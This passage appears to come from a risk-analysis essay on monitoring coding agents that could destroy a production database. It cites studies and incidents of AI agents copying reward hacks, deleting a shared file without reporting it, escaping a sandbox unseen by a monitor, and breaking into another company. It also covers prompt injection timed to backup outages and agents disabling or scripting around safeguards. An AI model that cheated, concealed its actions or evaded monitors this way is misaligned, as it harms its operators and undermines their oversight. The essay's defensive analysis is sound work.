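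Trials are less independent when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six AI models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If destructive shortcuts spread in the same way, 30,000 trials by agents with a clean shared record would be weak evidence of the rate after one bad example entered the record.

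The effect also outlasted the original task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. The shared record is therefore part of the agents' configuration. After a destructive shortcut appears in the record, a monitor should use a higher attempt rate for every agent that has read it. Deleting the entry would not be enough to restore the old rate.

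### After the AI model changes

An update to the AI model can change the attempt rate more than the loss of a safeguard changes the rest of the calculation. The clearest evidence is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the security company Gray Swan reports as an average over 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from the same tests, reported by Faisal and by InternetUA in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

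| AI model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. If destructive attempts varied as widely, replacing the best AI model in the table with the worst would raise the risk from 10⁻⁸ to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Suspending the backups would raise it less. Switching models within one product family could also change the risk, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

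These percentages don't belong in the risk model because they measure cheating, not the destruction of databases, though there is some reason to think the two are connected. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the argument in its title, and InternetUA cites an Anthropic study in which AI models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misconduct. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which resembles the accident modeled here, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. The company could use the tracker to decide which AI models to test first, then measure destructive attempts itself.

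The attempt rate also depends on the agent's instructions. Kouremetis gave 22 AI models the same 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions, and the strictest set reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, though some of this may be chance because there were only 23 tasks per set. A company that rewrites its agents' instructions should therefore repeat the test even if the model stays the same.

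A new AI model can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives figures from one of the institute's tests. Agents tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The increase may partly come from greater skill at escaping, so the figure does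 not measure only the monitor's performance.

If the reviewer's miss rate tripled in the same way, from 0.1 to 0.3, every risk in the coding-agent model would triple. With both other safeguards out, the company would reach its first action level in under five minutes. A reviewer that reads the agent's written reasoning could also lose accuracy if the agent can work out more without writing it down, because the written reasoning may then reveal less about a dangerous command. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

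However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Refusals lower the attempt rate, while unnoticed escapes raise a safeguard's failure probability. The company needs both numbers because an update can improve one and worsen the other.

The harm from each failure can grow as well. UK AISI warns, according to The Decoder, that cheating could have worse consequences as AI models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. In this example, a more capable agent might find a route to the live database that the old one never noticed. The company should therefore retest the separation after each update.

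Waiting for 30,000 clean trials before using a new AI model may be impractical. Gray Swan's reports on three Gemini 4 models, for example, are dated within nine days of each other in November. The company deploying the agent could instead start with a cautious estimate based on fewer trials. After 3,000 relevant trials with no destructive attempt, the upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000, so every risk in the first table is ten times as high and every time limit is a tenth as long. The time limits can get longer as clean trials accumulate. In the meantime, the company could give the new agent only tasks that don't need write access.

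### An attacker who chooses the moment

The calculation treats a destructive attempt as equally likely in every configuration. This is reasonable for mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker who hides instructions in a document the agent reads can tell the agent to wait until the backups stop.

Suppose the agent can reach a live credential 1 percent of the time and the backups are suspended 1 percent of the time, independently. The two conditions overlap for 53 minutes a year. A destructive attempt at a random moment has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of destroying the database. During those 53 minutes the chance is 1 in 10, or 560 times as high.

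The fixed rules help here more than the calculated limits. If agents lose write access whenever both safeguards are out, the attacker's best opportunity is a period with only the backups suspended, when one attempt in 200 succeeds. The company should also hide the risk monitor's display from its agents, since it shows when an attack is most likely to succeed.

An attacker can choose the wording too. If the attacker finds a command that the reviewer always misses, approval gives no protection, and one attempt in 20 succeeds while the backups are suspended. Finding such a command may take many tries, but attackers can keep trying. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the chance of breaking an AI model's safeguards ranged from 0.3 percent per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 231 attempts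 on the first and six on the second for an even chance of succeeding, though breaking safeguards in a competition is different from destroying a database.

For attacks, the company should track the current chance that an attempt succeeds and set a fixed limit on it. An average attack frequency from past months would be of little use, because one person's decision can change how often attacks happen overnight.

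### An agent that changes its own configuration

An agent can find a key, connect to the live database and delete it in three tool calls. A monitor that calculates the risk only once, at the start of the task, would show 10⁻⁸ throughout. The monitor therefore has to work out the effect of each call before the call runs, as Google DeepMind's monitor does. It would then show a fiftyfold increase in risk before a command to pause the backups ran, and could hold the command for approval.

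Checking each call is not enough, because an agent can write a script that searches for keys, connects and deletes, then run it with a single command. The monitor should therefore count a credential as within reach as soon as it is in any file the agent can read, even if the agent has not opened it. This raises the calculated risk in many harmless cases and gives the company a reason to remove credentials from those files.

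The three failure probabilities assume that the safeguards are working when the destructive command arrives, but an agent that intends to delete the database may disable them first if it can. The only reliable upper limit on the loss rate is then the attempt rate, 1 in 10,000 per task, or one loss a day. To justify the lower figures, the company has to keep approval settings, backup schedules and the monitor under accounts that no agent can use.

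The monitor also needs a rule for missing information. If it cannot confirm that last night's backup finished, it should treat recovery as failed. Otherwise an agent could lower the displayed risk by breaking the connection between the monitor and the backup system.

Blocking one route can make another more likely. When Kouremetis made the instructions stricter, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test equipment. The company should therefore measure how often agents attempt the routes still open after it adds a safeguard. Of the 3,607 public reports, only 24 describe an agent modifying itself, but 237 involve unauthorised access and 49 involve misused credentials.

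### Harms that nobody listed

The model contains only one accident, so it shows a low risk even while an agent causes another kind of harm. An agent might email the database to a stranger or change a few hundred prices by mistake. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and notices the wrong prices on day 31, every remaining copy contains them. Separation may have failed and recovery is certain to fail, but the reviewer had no destructive command to miss.

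Analysts can add these accidents once they think of them. Reports from other companies help, but they are hard to categorise. Reward Hacking in the Wild used a classifier with fourteen categories of misbehaviour, and it still put 43 percent of the reports under "other misalignment", though some of those also belong to a more specific category.

A surprising accident may happen outside the system the analyst was trying to protect. InternetUA describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An analyst who asked only what could happen to the test environment would not have included a break-in at another company.

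Limiting what an agent can reach protects against some harms that nobody has foreseen. For example, an agent with no route to the internet cannot attack another company, whatever its reason for trying. The limits also prevent the agent from doing some useful work. The risk model cannot be used to judge whether the protection is worth that loss, because it does not include unforeseen harms.

### Three existing proposals

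Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt PRA to general-purpose AI systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They object to dividing an AI model into parts with separate failure rates, because its internal workings do not break down that way. They also point out that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not know about. The coding-agent model avoids the first objection by treating the AI model as a single event and dividing only its surroundings into parts, but the second objection still applies.

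They recommend bands as wide as a factor of ten in place of exact probabilities. Suppose each of the four numbers in the coding-agent model could be off by up to a factor of three in either direction. The risk with everything working could then be anywhere from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶ per task. That range is too wide to set a time limit in hours. But losing both separation and recovery would still multiply the risk by at least 100, because the uncertain attempt rate and approval rate affect both configurations equally.

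Their method searches for hazards across an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the resources available to it, and produces a report card for the system. It would help the company decide which accidents to include. Because it does not recalculate the risk when a backup fails, it would supplement a risk monitor rather than replace it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, concentrate on the agent's surroundings because researchers understand those better than an AI model's capabilities and tendencies. They ask the agent's owner to examine where it is used, what resources it can act through, and what it is permitted to do. For each new permission, the owner should weigh the benefit against the risk and grant only what the task needs. The owner should therefore reassess the risk whenever the permissions change.

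This approach would have caught the write access to live data in the Replit incident, and it needs no failure rates. But without them, it cannot show that suspending the backups is worse than exposing the credential, or how quickly someone has to act. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future agent might persuade a badly informed user to grant it more permissions, a danger the coding-agent model leaves out. The change would look authorised, so the monitor should recalculate the risk after every change, no matter who approved it.

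*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) proposes treating AI failures as dependent rather than independent, but it barely develops the idea and gives no figures for how strong the dependence is. It also suggests running a simpler, deterministic system in parallel that takes over when the risk rises. The company could do this by having fixed scripts handle essential database work whenever its agents lose write access.

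The proposal matters most for approval, if the reviewer is an AI model. The same hidden instruction could mislead the agent into deleting the database and the reviewer into allowing it. If the reviewer is given no credit, the risk with everything working rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per task. The true figure is probably in between. The company could estimate it by testing the reviewer on destructive commands its agents had actually attempted, along with the text that prompted them, instead of on invented commands. At one attempt in 10,000 tasks, collecting 29 real commands would take about a month.
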